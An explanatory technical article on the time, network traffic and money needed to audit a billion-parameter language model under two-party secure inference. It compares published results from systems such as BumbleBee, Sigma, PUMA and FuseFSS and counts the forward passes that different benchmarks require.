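# What it costs to audit a billion-parameter language model under two-party secure inference

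## The private audit and the parts of its bill

In an audit of a language model, someone outside the company that built the model runs it on a set of questions and reports how well it did. In a private audit, the company doesn't see the questions and the auditor doesn't see the model. Two-party secure inference, a family of cryptographic methods, makes this possible. The two sides exchange messages that look random to each of them and obtain the model's answers, or only a score, without seeing each other's data. However, running the model this way takes far more time and network traffic than running it normally, and an audit may need thousands of runs.

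### Two secrets and one score

An auditor who sends test questions through a developer's public interface hands them over in plain text, and they may turn up in the next model's training data. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, cite a survey that put the number of benchmark samples leaked to closed models in this way at 4.7 million. A developer who hands over the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, gives away the product. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights in the clear for the sake of protecting a benchmark. (They got round the problem with a secure enclave, hardware that keeps a computation encrypted in memory and certifies which software is running.)

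Rajore and colleagues write the setting down as follows. The auditor holds items $x_1, \dots, x_t$, each of them one test question, with correct labels $l_1, \dots, l_t$. The developer holds the weights $w$. Both know the architecture $M$, meaning the number and shape of the model's layers. For each item a bit $z_i$ equals 1 if $M(w, x_i) = l_i$ and 0 otherwise, and the only output is the accuracy:

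$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} z_i$$

So the architecture is not secret. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and note that the length of the text generally stays visible too. An auditor who wants to hide it can pad every item to the same length, but the padding adds to the cost of the audit.

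Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell proposed this kind of test in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018). Their motivating example was Volkswagen, whose engineers knew the emissions test and built engines that passed it. They prove that for any finite test on an infinite domain, some model answers every test item correctly and is wrong everywhere else. A test that the seller knows therefore guarantees nothing in the worst case, so they propose using secure computation to calculate the score while keeping the test secret. They also note that the score leaks information, so a seller who submits many models and collects their scores can gradually learn the test. If the auditor releases only a pass or a fail, with some random noise near the threshold, $n$ items can test roughly $n^2$ models before they need replacing.

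The demonstration used three servers and a small loan-pricing model of 32 decision trees, rather than two parties and a language model. Applying the model to a customer's data took 15.4 seconds, and each server exchanged about 125 MB with the others. Even with a model this small, interaction between the servers took most of the time, at 13.5 seconds, while setup took 1 second and advance computation 0.9.

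### Arithmetic on numbers that neither side can see

Additive secret sharing is the basic tool. Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so that 107 counts as 7. Real systems wrap at a power of two. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024), a secure-inference system for graphics processors, uses 48-bit numbers for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. If the auditor's secret is 7, the auditor draws a random number, 62, keeps it, and sends the developer 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which counts as 7. The developer learns nothing about the secret from the 45, because without the 62, every secret from 0 to 99 is equally likely. The developer splits its own secret, 5, in the same way, sending 81 to the auditor and keeping 24.

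To add the two secrets, each party adds the shares it holds and keeps only the last two digits. The auditor gets 62 + 81 = 143, which becomes 43, and the developer gets 45 + 24 = 69. These shares add up to 112, which becomes 12, the sum of the secrets 7 and 5. Neither party has to send a message to add its shares, so addition creates no network traffic.

Multiplication is different. The product (62 + 45) × (81 + 24) expands into four terms. The auditor can work out 62 × 81 alone and the developer can work out 45 × 24 alone, but 62 × 24 and 45 × 81 each need one number from either side, and sending those numbers in the clear would give away the secrets. A standard way out is the Beaver triple: three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c = ab$, with $a$ and $b$ random, which the parties hold in shared form from the start. Say $a = 3$, $b = 9$ and $c = 27$, though neither party knows these values. The parties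 use their shares to reveal two differences, $d = 7 - 3 = 4$ and $e = 5 - 9 = -4$. Each is a secret minus a random number, so it gives nothing away. Then

$$xy = c + d\,b + e\,a + d\,e = 27 + 36 - 12 - 16 = 35$$

and each party can compute its share of the right-hand side alone, since $d$ and $e$ are now public.

That multiplication used one triple and one round. A round is one exchange of messages in which a party must wait for the other's reply. The triple can't be reused, because if the parties masked a second secret with the same $a$, the difference between the two revealed numbers would equal the difference between the two secrets. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) prevents this leak by drawing a fresh mask for every value.

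A transformer, the design behind current language models, consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which suit the method fairly well. The parties can reveal all the differences for a matrix in the same message, so the multiplication takes a single round, regardless of how much data they exchange. Systems store decimals such as 1.5 as scaled whole numbers, and multiplying two of these applies the scale twice. The parties must therefore rescale after each multiplication, and doing that securely takes further interaction.

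The harder part is everything that is not a sum or a product. Softmax, which each attention layer uses to turn a list of scores into proportions, is the clearest case:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{x_i - x_{\max}}}{\sum_j e^{x_j - x_{\max}}}$$

Gupta and colleagues find the maximum by a knockout tournament. They compare the scores in pairs, keep the winners and repeat, using two rounds per stage. A list of 128 scores takes seven stages, or 14 rounds. They then use table look-ups for the exponentials, a sum that needs no communication, another look-up for the division, a multiplication and a rescaling. Activation functions, which apply a nonlinear function to each number inside a layer, each take less work but are far more numerous. GeLU, for example, takes 5 rounds in the version for graphics processors and 7 in the one for ordinary processors.

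For a 128-token input to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Gupta and colleagues count 131,072 softmaxes and 45 million activations. All the softmaxes in one layer can run in parallel, so the number of rounds grows with the number of layers. With 32 layers, the maxima alone take 32 × 14 = 448 rounds. These rounds add about 0.02 seconds of waiting on the local network of the Sigma experiments, where a round trip takes 0.05 milliseconds. They add about 31 seconds on the 70-millisecond wide-area link that *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) takes as typical of parties in different places.

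Three other tools recur in the systems that run language models:

- **Homomorphic encryption** lets one party compute on data that the other has encrypted, without holding the key. It keeps messages few and makes computation heavy. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *BumbleBee*, use it for the cross terms of matrix products.
- **Oblivious transfer** involves a sender with two messages and a receiver who picks one. The receiver learns only the chosen message, and the sender never learns which it was. Lu and colleagues rely on it for the non-linear functions.
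- **Function secret sharing (FSS)** splits a function between the parties instead of a number. Each party holds a key, applies it alone to a masked input that both can see, and gets a share of the function's output. If the secret is 7 and the mask is 30, both parties see 37, and the two keys together encode a question such as "is this number, less 30, above zero?" while neither key reveals the 30.

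FSS reduces the messages the two parties exchange, but it requires keys that somebody has to produce, and each key works only once. In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), which concerns a much smaller model with every input secret, using FSS for comparisons cut the rounds from 1,727 to 90 and the traffic from 481 MB to 41.5 MB per sample.

### Passes, phases and trust

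Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the whole model over some tokens, ending in a prediction of the next token. The prefill is the forward pass that processes the whole prompt at once and predicts the first token of the answer. If the item needs a longer answer, each further token takes a decode step, which is a forward pass that processes the token just produced and predicts the next one. An answer of 200 tokens takes one prefill and 199 decode steps.

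In ordinary inference, a decode step takes little computation because it processes one token, while the prefill may process hundreds. The difference is smaller under secure inference because the single token must still pass through every layer, and the layers account for most of the communication rounds. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) reports that the latency of secure decoding is insensitive to input length.

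The work also divides into an offline and an online phase. The offline phase, or preprocessing, covers everything that does not depend on the inputs, such as drawing random masks and making triples and FSS keys. The online phase can start only once the inputs are known. In Gupta and colleagues' system, a third party called the dealer does the preprocessing, hands out the material, and then takes no part in the computation, so the system is not strictly two-party. A dealer who colluded with the developer could unmask the auditor's questions, so the audit needs a third organisation that both sides trust. Lu and colleagues' system does not use a dealer.

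A second kind of trust concerns the parties' own conduct. Semi-honest security protects against a party that follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees. Malicious security also protects against a party that departs from the protocol, but it costs more. Das and colleagues class 55 of the 62 systems they review as semi-honest and 4 as malicious. The scarcity of malicious security is a concern for audits because the developer has a stake in the score and so a reason to cheat. Buchsbaum and colleagues preferred malicious security wherever possible and used it in their three-server demonstration. Even malicious security cannot by itself establish that the developer has entered the weights of the product on sale, because each party chooses its own input.

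### The accounting identity

With these terms the bill for an audit fits on one line:

**total cost = items × forward passes per item × cost per pass + one-time setup**

One-time setup is whatever the parties do once, however many items follow, such as agreeing on encryption keys. The cost per pass has four components:

- **compute seconds**, the time the processors spend working;
- **bytes sent** between the parties during the online phase;
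- **rounds**, each of which adds one network delay;
- **preprocessing material**, the triples and keys that someone must generate, deliver and store before the pass can run.

These components add up separately, in their own units, such as seconds or bytes. Converting one into another requires a particular network and price list. Parties can run several items through the protocol as a batch, and those items then share their rounds. The drug–target study therefore reports rounds per batch, whatever the batch size, but megabytes per sample. For rounds, the identity should count batches instead of items. The amortised cost is the total divided by the number of items that share it.

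There are three ways to measure what the audit takes. Wall-clock time is how long the parties wait for the score. Total machine time is the sum of the time each machine is occupied, whether it is working or waiting. The monetary cost is what the parties pay for machines, storage and data transfer.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose an audit runs 1,000 items one at a time, with one forward pass each. Each pass takes 10 seconds of computing, 10 GB of online traffic, 500 rounds and 100 GB of preprocessing material delivered in advance. The link carries 1 GB per second. Huang and colleagues used Amazon's cloud prices of about $0.001 per second for a machine with one graphics processor, and $0.02 per gigabyte transferred. The table uses both prices and leaves out the work of generating the keys.

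| | Same building (0.02 ms delay) | Different cities (70 ms delay) | Different cities, ten pairs of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time, online | 5.6 hours | 15.3 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Machine time, online | 11 hours | 31 hours | 31 hours |
| Money | $2,240 | $2,310 | $2,310 |

Placing the two parties far apart nearly triples the audit's running time and raises its cost by 3%. Using ten pairs of machines, each with its own link, cuts the time tenfold without changing the cost. Data transfer makes up $2,200 of the bill in every column, and $2,000 of that is for preprocessing material. The wall-clock row excludes the time needed to transfer this material, which would add 28 hours if the parties fetched it during the audit over a single 1 GB link.

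Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller models. The monetary cost depended mainly on the volume of data, and for FSS mainly on the volume of offline data. Machines still drew power while waiting on the network, and for the smallest models waiting could use nearly half the energy. Idle time is expensive, however, on a dedicated high-speed port, which they price at $0.0236 per second, more than twenty times the machine's rate.

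Quoted times can mislead most in how they treat preprocessing. Huang and colleagues report that one FSS inference on BERT-Base, a 110-million-parameter model, takes 2.3 seconds on a local network for the online phase and 24 seconds with preprocessing included. The shorter time applies when the auditor's keys are already on disk. An audit that uses keys faster than the dealer can replace them slows towards the longer time, and the parties pay for the keys in either case.

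## What a published per-token figure measures

Research groups that run a 7-billion-parameter model under secure inference usually report a time per output token, such as eight minutes or 23 seconds. Most of the computation goes into processing the prompt, and each group chose its own prompt length, machines, network and which steps to time. In the accounting identity, this figure is the time for one forward pass under one set of conditions. Multiplying it by the number of items gives a sound estimate only if the audit's items and machines resemble those in the experiment.

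### One token out, but eight or 128 tokens in

BumbleBee, a dealer-free system by Lu and colleagues, ran LLaMA-7B on two rented cloud machines, each with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor. The link between them carried 1 gigabit per second (Gbps) in each direction, with a round trip of 0.5 milliseconds. The system took 7.96 minutes to produce one new token from an eight-token prompt, and the parties exchanged 6.27 GB. That time covers the whole protocol, including preprocessing, but not loading the model from disk. An eight-token prompt is about six words long, shorter than most test questions.

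Gupta and colleagues gave their system, Sigma, a prompt of 128 tokens. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters produced its next token in 23.09 seconds with 12.07 GB of traffic, and the 13-billion version took 37.59 seconds and 18.90 GB. Each party had an A6000 graphics processor and 1 TB of memory, and the link carried 9.4 Gbps. The clock covers only the online phase, so it leaves out the making and delivery of the FSS keys, which come to 255 GB for the 7-billion model. Ordinary inference took 0.37 seconds, so Sigma's online phase was about 62 times slower. (An appendix to the same paper gives 27 seconds for the secure run, and hence a factor of 73.)

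Sigma's reported run was 21 times faster than BumbleBee's and sent twice as much data, but the data figures can't be meaningfully compared because the prompts differed in length. When Lu and colleagues ran BumbleBee on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, a 128-token prompt produced 6.61 GB of traffic. That is more than LLaMA-7B needed for eight tokens, although LLaMA-7B is over fifty times larger.

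Cost does not grow in simple proportion to length either. Gupta and colleagues varied the prompt for GPT-2:

| Input tokens | Time | Traffic | Time per input token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.86 s | 0.37 GB | 13 ms |
| 128 | 1.54 s | 0.82 GB | 12 ms |
| 256 | 3.06 s | 1.98 GB | 12 ms |
| 512 | 7.50 s | 5.30 GB | 15 ms |
| 1,024 | 21.36 s | 15.95 GB | 21 ms |

When the prompt grows eightfold, from 128 to 1,024 tokens, the time grows 14-fold and the traffic 19-fold. Attention causes the faster growth, because a prompt of $k$ tokens needs $k$ softmaxes over up to $k$ scores each, so that part of the work grows with $k^2$. In a 7-billion-parameter model, matrix products make up more of the total, so the faster growth probably starts at longer prompts. A per-token figure measured at 128 tokens will still underestimate the cost of a long-document test.

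For short prompts the error runs the other way. The evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, whose 2026 system FuseFSS replaces Sigma's protocols for non-linear functions and leaves the rest alone. They ran both systems on the same pair of newer graphics processors (RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell), with LLaMA-7B and with the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1. These are online times again:

| Input tokens | Sigma, 7B | FuseFSS, 7B | Sigma, 8B | FuseFSS, 8B |
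|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.05 s | 5.57 s | 6.52 s | 6.21 s |
| 32 | 7.65 s | 6.51 s | 8.50 s | 7.68 s |
| 64 | 10.92 s | 8.93 s | 12.48 s | 10.62 s |

Sigma's three running times for the 7-billion-parameter model lie almost exactly on a straight line, with a fixed 4.5 seconds per pass plus 0.1 seconds per input token. FuseFSS has a similar fixed time but adds less per token, which is why its advantage over Sigma grows from 9% at 16 tokens to 22% at 64. Its total time divided by the number of input tokens falls from 0.35 seconds at 16 tokens to 0.14 at 64. If Sigma's line holds down to a single token, a one-token pass would still take about 4.6 seconds, which matters for any item whose answer takes many decode steps.

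The timings from Ma and colleagues are the most recent two-party results discussed here, but they are for smaller models than Sigma's largest. Das and colleagues gathered papers up to July 2026 and found that the largest dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) run under conventional cryptographic protection was still Sigma's 13-billion-parameter model from 2024.

### Where BumbleBee's eight minutes go

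Lu and colleagues published a breakdown of the LLaMA-7B run by operation. Grouped, with both directions of traffic added together, it looks like this:

| Operation | Time | Share of time | Traffic | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear projections | 316 s | 66% | 1,229 MB | 19% |
| Matrix products inside attention | 12 s | 2% | 803 MB | 13% |
| SiLU activation | 17 s | 4% | 2,182 MB | 34% |
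| Multiplications in normalisation and softmax | 17 s | 3% | 1,924 MB | 30% |
| Other steps of softmax, normalisation and token choice | 12 s | 3% | 201 MB | 3% |
| Looking up the prompt's tokens | 11 s | 2% | 80 MB | 1% |
| Time not assigned to any operation | 92 s | 19% | | |
| **Total** | **478 s** | | **6,420 MB** | |

The linear projections multiply the text's internal representation by the model's weight matrices. There are 225 of them, seven in each of the 32 layers and one at the output. BumbleBee does them with homomorphic encryption, which requires a lot of computation but little communication. The activations require little computation but a lot of communication. SiLU, LLaMA's activation function, takes 17 seconds and accounts for a third of the traffic. Lu and colleagues attribute about half of the traffic to the activations as a whole, which fits if that total includes softmax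 and its share of the multiplications.

Sending data takes up little of the eight minutes. At 1 Gbps, 6.27 GB takes at most 54 seconds to send, even if the parties never send at the same time. A link ten times faster would therefore save less than a minute, while faster encrypted arithmetic could save several. Lu and colleagues name specialised hardware as the next step and cite work in which graphics processors sped up one encrypted operation by up to two orders of magnitude.

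Rough arithmetic suggests that a longer prompt wouldn't spread the 316 seconds over more tokens. The weight matrices hold about 6.6 billion numbers, so eight tokens need some 53 billion multiplications, which BumbleBee performed at about 167 million per second. In a separate benchmark, Lu and colleagues multiplied a 128-row matrix by a 768-by-768 matrix in 0.51 seconds, a rate of about 148 million per second. The rate is similar for eight rows and 128, so the time should grow roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. GPT-2's time did, rising from 1.48 minutes for 64 tokens to 3.06 for 128. On this estimate, the linear projections alone for a 128-token prompt on LLaMA-7B would take nearly an hour and a half.

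An earlier preprint of the BumbleBee paper gave about 14 minutes for the same eight-token test, while the version published in 2025 gives 7.96 minutes. Das and colleagues still use the older result, 832 seconds and 5.6 GB, as the starting point for one of their projections to larger models. Traffic is the quickest way to tell the two results apart, because the later one is 1.7 times faster but uses 12% more data.

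### The same software on another network

Gupta and colleagues repeated their test on a link of 305 megabits per second with a 60-millisecond round trip, closer to what two organisations in different cities might have. The time rose from 23 seconds to 5.72 minutes for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 38 seconds to 8.34 minutes for the 13-billion-parameter model, while the traffic stayed the same.

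BERT-tiny, a much smaller model in the same test, helps separate the time spent waiting for replies from the time spent sending data. It has two layers and sends only 0.02 GB, yet it took 7.2 seconds on the slow link, against 0.09 on the fast one. Nearly all of the 7.2 seconds is waiting, at about 3.4 seconds per layer. If a layer of Llama 2 needs a similar number of rounds, waiting accounts for around 110 of the 343 seconds across its 32 layers. Most of the remainder is the time needed to send 12 GB over the link. Batching items would reduce only the waiting.

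A slower link affects BumbleBee less, at least with a large model. BERT-base with 128 tokens took 2.55 minutes at 1 Gbps and 4.86 minutes at 400 Mbps with a 4-millisecond round trip. That run produced almost the same traffic as LLaMA-7B with eight tokens, so the slower link might add two or three minutes to LLaMA-7B's 7.96 minutes.

Running times carry over poorly from one set-up to another, as repeat runs by other groups show. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that splits every secret among three servers and stays private as long as no two of them collude. In the original test, on servers with a link of about 5 Gbps, the system took 34 seconds to process a 128-token sentence with BERT-base. When Lu and colleagues ran the same software on their BumbleBee machines at 1 Gbps, it took 131 seconds, though the traffic was 10.77 GB both times.

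One system's lead over another can also shrink when other researchers run both. In Lu and colleagues' tests, BumbleBee finished BERT-base 3.5 times faster than BOLT, another two-party system. When Ma and colleagues tried both on their own processors, BumbleBee took 290 seconds, while BOLT took 295 seconds as measured by one party and 354 as measured by the other. Ma and colleagues call these best-effort runs and warn against reading much into them, and a poor installation of BumbleBee could explain the result. BOLT's traffic, however, was 58 GB in one laboratory and 60 GB in the other, so published traffic is a much safer basis for a cost estimate than published time.

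Ma and colleagues' figures for Sigma's traffic are 7% higher than Gupta and colleagues' for every model the two papers share except the smallest, where rounding hides the difference. A gigabyte of $2^{30}$ bytes is also 7% larger than one of $10^9$ bytes, so the two groups almost certainly measured the same thing in different units. They may also disagree about what the number covers. Ma and colleagues treat it as the traffic in one direction and double it when they estimate times on slower networks. If they are right, each party would have to send 18.90 GB over the 305-megabit link for the 13-billion-parameter model. That would take at least 8.3 minutes, and the whole run took 8.34, which leaves almost no time for computing or waiting. The figure therefore probably includes both directions already.

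A speed-up measured on a fast connection can also shrink on a slow one. For BERT-base, Ma and colleagues measured FuseFSS as 1.40 times faster than Sigma. They then projected both systems' times on slower networks with a formula much like the accounting identity, adding computing time, data divided by bandwidth, and rounds multiplied by delay. The speed-up falls to 1.19 on their "LAN" and 1.12 on their "WAN", because FuseFSS mainly reduces computation, which is a small part of the total time on a slow network. Papers also use "WAN" for different speeds. Theirs carries 400 megabytes per second, while the one in the BumbleBee tests carries 400 megabits per second, an eighth as much.

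### What a second token costs

None of the two-party results for LLaMA-scale models above goes beyond one output token. Dong and colleagues generated a second one, which makes it possible to subtract. They used three servers with 128 processor threads and 1 TB of memory each, and a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds:

| Input tokens | Output tokens | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 122 s | 0.91 GB |
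| 8 | 1 | 200 s | 1.79 GB |
| 8 | 2 | 365 s | 3.86 GB |

Going from four input tokens to eight adds 78 seconds and 0.89 GB, or about 20 seconds and 0.22 GB per token. Going from one output token to two adds 164 seconds and 2.06 GB. The second output token therefore takes about eight times as long as an extra prompt token, and nearly as long as the whole first pass.

The time alone would fit a decode step that processes one token but still runs every layer. The traffic fits less well, because one more token should add about 0.22 GB and it added nine times that. The text was nine tokens long by then, eight from the prompt and one newly generated, so PUMA most likely put all nine through the model again. Ordinary inference avoids this by keeping the intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache. If PUMA had no such cache in this test, the 164 seconds is the time for a second prefill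 and would rise with the length of the prompt. Das and colleagues treat the same 164 seconds as the time for one token excluding prefill, which the traffic makes doubtful.

The PUMA results also show that one experiment can yield several per-token figures. The paper's full title describes running LLaMA-7B "in Five Minutes", and the abstract gives about five minutes for one token. In the results table, one token takes 200 seconds. Over two tokens the average is 182 seconds per token, and the second alone takes 164. Each figure fairly describes something different, and an auditor who multiplies the wrong one by 10,000 items could be off by several hundred hours.

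### Cost per input token

Dividing by the length of the prompt removes the most obvious distortion:

| System and model | Parties | Input tokens | Time | Time per input token | Traffic per input token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee, LLaMA-7B | 2 | 8 | 478 s | 60 s | 784 MB |
| Sigma, Llama 2 7B | 2 and a dealer | 128 | 23.1 s | 0.18 s | 94 MB |
| Sigma, Llama 2 13B | 2 and a dealer | 128 | 37.6 s | 0.29 s | 148 MB |
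| FuseFSS, LLaMA-7B | 2 and a dealer | 64 | 8.9 s | 0.14 s | not published |
| PUMA, LLaMA-7B | 3 | 8 | 200 s | 25 s | 224 MB |

Sigma goes from 21 times faster than BumbleBee to about 330 times faster, and its traffic falls from twice BumbleBee's to an eighth of it. For several reasons, these figures are not enough to conclude that Sigma is the better system overall.

Part of the gap still comes from prompt length. The table spreads Sigma's fixed 4.5 seconds per pass, measured on the newer graphics processors, over 128 tokens. For an eight-token prompt, the same linear estimate gives 5.3 seconds, or 0.66 seconds per token, which reduces Sigma's lead over BumbleBee to about 90-fold. No one has published a BumbleBee time for LLaMA-7B at 128 tokens, so the two systems can't be compared at that length.

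Hardware accounts for another large part. Gupta and colleagues also wrote a version of Sigma for ordinary processors. With four threads, it took 86 seconds to compute the activations, softmaxes and normalisations of Llama 2 7B on 128 tokens, about 16 times as long as the 5.2 seconds on the graphics processor. BumbleBee used ordinary processors throughout, but with many more threads.

BumbleBee's reported time includes everything the two parties do, while Sigma's starts after the keys are in place. How much this matters depends on whose estimate of the key costs is used. Gupta and colleagues report 1.72 seconds for Sigma on BERT-base, which rises to 17.5 seconds when their own times for generating the keys and sending them at 9.4 Gbps are added. Lu and colleagues assumed that the keys for both parties would be sent at 1 Gbps and estimated about four minutes for the same inference, which makes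 Sigma slower than BumbleBee at 2.55 minutes. For the 7-billion-parameter model, counting the keys would add about 2 GB per input token to Sigma's traffic, and BumbleBee would again send less.

Finally, the systems do not offer the same protection. Sigma and FuseFSS need a dealer whom both sides trust, so the 0.18-second figure is of no use to an auditor who can't find one. PUMA needs a third server that takes part in every step, and BumbleBee needs neither. Ma and colleagues treat the model's weights as public unless they state otherwise, but their method also works with secret weights, which an audit of a proprietary model would require.

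### One comparable pair in 1,891

Das and colleagues examined this problem across the whole field. They recorded the model, the protection, the costs and the test conditions for each of their 62 systems on a standard card. They then compared all 1,891 pairs of systems using eight tests. The examples in the right-hand column come from the systems above.

| Test | What has to match | Example of a mismatch or gap |
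|---|---|---|
| Privacy | What stays secret, and what leaks | Secret weights in BumbleBee, public by default in FuseFSS |
| Threat | The kind of attacker and the parties involved | Two parties, two and a dealer, or three |
| Workload | The type of model and task | BERT classifies a text, LLaMA generates one |
| Fidelity | How closely the system reproduces the original model | An exact function or an approximation |
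| Cost | Which phases the clock covers | Whole protocol in BumbleBee, online phase in Sigma |
| Amortisation | Whether a batch shares the cost | A single prompt or an average over many |
| Network | The class of bandwidth and delay | Sigma at 9.4 Gbps or at 305 megabits per second |
| Reporting | Whether time, traffic and rounds are all available | No published traffic for FuseFSS on LLaMA-7B |

The outcome of each test is pass, fail or unknown. One failure makes the pair not comparable. If nothing fails but some information is missing, Das and colleagues allow the two systems to be described side by side but not ranked. Only a pair that passes all eight tests counts as directly comparable.

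Of the 1,891 pairs, one passed every test, 92 had no open conflict but lacked information, and 1,798 failed at least one test. The parties and attackers conflicted in 1,422 pairs, and fidelity conflicted in 999. The comparable pair was Euston and NEXUS, two systems based on homomorphic encryption. It passed because one system's developers had reimplemented the other. The two papers still differ on whether the total time includes the user's preparatory work.

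Researchers often compare BOLT and BumbleBee, but the pair passes only six of the eight tests. Both are two-party systems that combine homomorphic encryption with other protocols, and both have results for BERT-base. The other two tests are unknown because the BOLT paper doesn't state whether its published figure is an average over a batch, and the BumbleBee paper gives round counts only for individual components.

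Only 395 of the 1,891 pairs of systems had compatible workloads. Most pairs were never meant to compete, and a classifier for short sentences has no reason to match a text generator. One comparable pair in 395 is therefore a fairer measure of the field than one in 1,891, though it is still very few. Requiring the same fidelity leaves 277 pairs, and adding the tests for threat, privacy and cost leaves 58. Das and colleagues attribute 339 of the 394 exclusions to real conflicts and 55 to gaps in reporting.

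The result also depends on how people read the papers. Das and colleagues filled in the cards by hand, then had a language model extract the same fields without access to their answers. The two readings agreed on 70% of factual fields overall, and on 87 to 98% of the fields that the tests rely on most, such as the kind of attacker. After checking the disagreements, they corrected 4% of the fields. Errors on that scale could move a few pairs between categories, but they couldn't account for the 1,422 conflicts over parties and attackers.

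Better cryptography contributed to the main speed-up in 49 of the 62 papers, but it was never the only cause. The model, the hardware, the accounting or something else had always changed as well. A newer system with a lower time per token may therefore save an auditor nothing if the improvement came from a change the auditor can't adopt.

Ma and colleagues ran FuseFSS and Sigma on the same graphics processors with the same prompts. Both systems are among the 62, but they are not the comparable pair, because the eight tests apply only to what each paper published about its own system. Their side-by-side run is still better evidence for choosing between the two systems than any pair of headline figures. It shows that, with a 64-token prompt on LLaMA-7B and the keys already in place, FuseFSS takes 18% less time than Sigma. No such run exists for BumbleBee and Sigma at this model size.

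## How many forward passes an audit needs

The number of forward passes in an audit depends on how the auditor marks an answer as well as on how many items there are. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has 14,042 items. GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, has 1,319, yet it can take almost 19 times as many passes. For costing purposes, the size of an audit of $n$ items is

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (P_i + D_i)$$

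where $P_i$ is the number of prefills that item $i$ needs and $D_i$ the number of decode steps.

### One pass per item, or several, or hundreds

The tests that take the least computation need one prediction per item. Each LAMBADA item is a passage with its last word missing, which the model has to supply. One prefill over the passage scores every token in the vocabulary, and the parties check whether the correct token scored highest. Finding the highest score among LLaMA's 32,000 tokens with a knockout tournament takes 15 stages, or 30 rounds, far fewer than the hundreds of rounds inside the layers. If the missing word is more than one token long, the auditor can add it to the end of the prompt, and one pass still checks the whole word because a prefill produces a prediction after every token.

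MMLU works the same way if the model answers with a letter. The parties compare the scores for A, B, C and D and ignore the rest of the vocabulary.

Some tests compare whole phrases. HellaSwag gives the start of a short description and four possible endings, and the model's answer is the ending to which it assigns the highest probability. For a prompt $x$ and an ending $c$ of $m$ tokens, the score is

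$$\log P(c \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(c_j \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1})$$

One prefill over the prompt and an ending gives every term in the sum, so an item with four endings takes four prefills. An auditor could also score MMLU this way, comparing the full text of the options, but the audit would then need 56,168 prefills instead of 14,042.

Free generation takes far more passes. On GSM8K, the model usually writes out its working before it gives a number, and every token after the first needs its own decode step unless the parties check several drafted tokens in one pass. Reasoning models and agents write much more. Even in ordinary inference, decode steps take nearly all the time. *Draft-KV* (2026) reports one question on which an 8-billion-parameter model wrote a draft answer for a smaller model, and 368 decode steps took 11.87 of the job's 12.02 seconds.

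The parties must also decide when to stop generating an answer. If they stop at the model's end-of-text marker, both of them learn how long the answer was. If they run every item to a fixed limit to hide the length, every item takes the maximum number of forward passes.

### Why a decode step costs less than a prefill

Each attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and uses the results to weight their values. The earlier keys and values don't change when a new token arrives, so with a key-value cache, only the new token has to go through the weight matrices.

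Two parties can keep the same cache in shared or encrypted form. Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues (2026), in *CryptoGen*, built a two-party system that does so, with homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and secret sharing for the non-linear functions. They compared it with BOLT, which has no cache, on GPT-2. These are times for one of the model's 12 layers:

| Tokens of text | Whole text again (BOLT) | One cached step (CryptoGen) | Ratio |
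|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.9 s | 9.6 s | 1.2 |
| 128 | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 1.7 |
| 256 | 81.1 s | 33.8 s | 2.4 |
| 512 | 225.7 s | 65.6 s | 3.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a saving of 4.4 to 7.6 times per token, which is larger than the layer timings show. In the cached step, multiplying by the weight matrices takes about 7 seconds at every length, which at 64 tokens is slower than BOLT. A ciphertext in these systems has 8,192 slots, too many for one token to fill, so CryptoGen has to arrange the data differently for decoding than for processing many tokens at once. The time spent comparing the new token with the cache grows with the text, and accounts for 57 of the 65.6 seconds at 512 tokens.

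Larger models seem to gain more from a cache. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption throughout, so the developer's server works alone on the auditor's encrypted question. For one layer of Llama-3-8B with 512 tokens of text, it reports 823 seconds with a simple cache, which is 28 and 39 times faster than two earlier systems without one (23,332 and 32,088 seconds). The paper calculates the earlier systems' times from operation counts instead of running those systems. Much of the saving comes from bootstrapping, the slow operation that clears accumulated noise from a ciphertext. Bootstrapping time falls from at least 14,000 seconds to 384, because one token fills far fewer ciphertexts than 512 do.

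With further improvements and an A100 graphics processor, Cachemir's time is 1.61 minutes per token. That figure needs caution, because *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured Cachemir at 8.16 minutes on the same type of graphics processor. The two teams share three authors, and their times on ordinary processors agree, at 4.25 hours. ROSETTA's own time was 5.18 minutes per token with 512 tokens of text and 6.79 minutes with about 8,000, so making the text about 16 times as long added only 31% to the time per token.

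However, in Yu, Soto and colleagues' system, each item needs its own encrypted cache, which takes up about 17 GB of memory for 1,024 tokens of Llama-3-8B. *MPCache* (2025) makes attention under secure computation more efficient by discarding or skipping cached tokens that seem unimportant. It notes that discarding may fail on tasks where the model later has to recall a discarded token, and an auditor might well include such tasks.

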